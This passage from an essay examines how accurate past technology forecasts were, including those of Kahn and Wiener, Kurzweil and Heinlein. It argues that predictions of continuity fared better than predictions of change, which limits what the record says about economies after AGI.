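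A prediction about a device's effects usually comes true only if the device appears and people use it as expected. If half of the devices appear and people use 70% of those as expected, 35% of the predictions about their effects will come true, which is about the share the three writers got right. Their record therefore doesn't show that they were especially bad at predicting social effects.

Other results don't fit the common view. In Albright's study, predictions about computers and communication were about 80% correct, and no other field did better than 50%. That gap is larger than the one between devices and consequences, and most of the other fields, such as aerospace and materials, also consisted largely of devices. Kahn and Wiener's worst predictions included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining and excavation. Hibernation failed as a technology, but the explosives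 worked. An American test in 1962 had already dug a crater about 100 metres deep. Fallout, cost and public opposition ended the programme, so a prediction apparently about a device failed because of what people would accept.

The volunteers who judged Kurzweil's claims about 2019 gave the best marks to two predictions about society. One was that a human underclass would still be a problem. The other was that people would try to protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption, databases would record almost everything they did, and privacy would remain a political issue. All five claims that every volunteer called false were about virtual reality and its uses. The privacy prediction was good for 1999, but both successful predictions were that an existing problem would continue, whereas most of the failures required something new to become widespread.

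The accuracy of a prediction may therefore depend as much on whether it describes continuity or change as on whether it describes society or devices. Heinlein correctly predicted continuity when he said there would still be wars in 2000. Questions about how people will live after AGI are mainly about changes, which past forecasts predicted less accurately.

### Cheap computers, ordinary growth

Kurzweil's forecasts are an unusually clear example of predicting a technology better than its economic effects. Computing became enormously cheaper after 2001, as he expected. In his essay of that year, he also wrote that the economy was capable of growing safely by more than 3.5% a year. FAI found that US growth exceeded 3.5% in only two years from 2002 to 2024. These were 2004, early in the housing boom, and 2021, when the economy was recovering from the pandemic. Kurzweil also wrote that recessions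 would probably be shallow and short, but the one that followed about seven years later was the deepest since the 1930s.

The claim makes sense as a prediction only if he expected faster growth to become normal, and it didn't. A defender could reply that "capable of" is not a forecast, and that two years of such growth are enough to show what the economy can do. But by his own account growth had recently exceeded 5%, so the claim would then have added almost nothing.

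The economist Arnold Kling reasoned at the time that if Kurzweil was right and output per person in 2025 was more than five times as high as when Kling wrote, Americans could easily pay for pensions and medical care. By FAI's figures, output per person rose from about $44,000 in 2005 to about $70,000, or 1.6 times as much. The first figure is in 2009 dollars, so if the second is in the dollars of a later year, the real increase was smaller.

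Kurzweil's explanation, in his 2024 book, is that GDP leaves out most of the value of digital products. Facebook's American revenue in 2015 was about $8 billion, but the time Americans spent on it would have been worth about $230 billion at the minimum wage. GDP does miss some of this value, but the method exaggerates how much. People would otherwise have spent that time on other things they value, such as watching television or meeting friends, so only the difference is a gain. FAI points out that if the benefits of AI reach people mainly as free or very cheap services, they won't appear in taxable income, and a government can't use them to pay pensions.

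FAI also considers a future in which better games and entertainment draw people away from work, so that AI's first large effect is on leisure. Even a perfect forecast of computing prices wouldn't be enough to tell whether to expect that future or one with much higher productivity.

### Ordinary change and AGI

All these scores come from a period when economies grew by a few per cent a year and people did all the difficult thinking. Whether the scores apply to AGI depends on which part of the record one uses.

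The predictors' faults carry over most easily to predictions about AGI, because vague wording, lenient scoring and overconfidence don't depend on the subject. Karnofsky thinks today's AI forecasts deserve more trust than Asimov's because people put far more work into them. They survey researchers, spend thousands of hours on reports, and practise giving probabilities that match how often they are right. Luu doubts this work helps when the central number is still a guess. In one report Karnofsky relies on, the chance of transformative AI ranges from 34% to 88% depending on how much cheaper computing becomes, and Luu thinks nobody with deep knowledge of chips estimated that fall in price. The objection is sound for that report but weaker against forecasts that extend a measured trend by a year or two.

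Failed predictions of AGI are poor evidence about when it will arrive. Forecasts of its arrival in 1985 or 2005 were wrong whether it arrives in 2035, in 2135 or never. The failures are still a good reason to distrust the people and methods that produced them.

Of these past predictions, the successful ones may be the least useful guide to society after AGI. Many of the best were predictions that something familiar would continue, and the central claim about AGI is that familiar things will stop. Wars and underclasses might well survive it. But a forecaster who expects most adults to have jobs in 2045 because most had jobs in 1985 and 2025 is assuming that employers will still need people to do the work, a condition AGI would remove.

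Faster discovery strengthens Popper's argument, and it would also reduce how far ahead Tetlock's experts can forecast. If their forecasts go wrong because of how much happens rather than how many years pass, a tenfold acceleration would cut their range from five years to about six months. The cut would be smaller for anything that depends on elections, court cases or childhoods.

People may be able to tell when the past record no longer applies, at least to the economy. FAI fitted a simple statistical model to American growth from the end of 2020 to 2025 and calculated the range in which growth in 2026 and 2027 should fall 99% of the time if nothing fundamental changes. Quarterly growth at an annual rate of 5% would be within that range, but 10% would be far outside it. Elon Musk has forecast double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months, which means by July 2027 at the latest. If that happens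 and the economy isn't just recovering from a slump, forecasters will have good reason to stop treating the past few decades as a guide.
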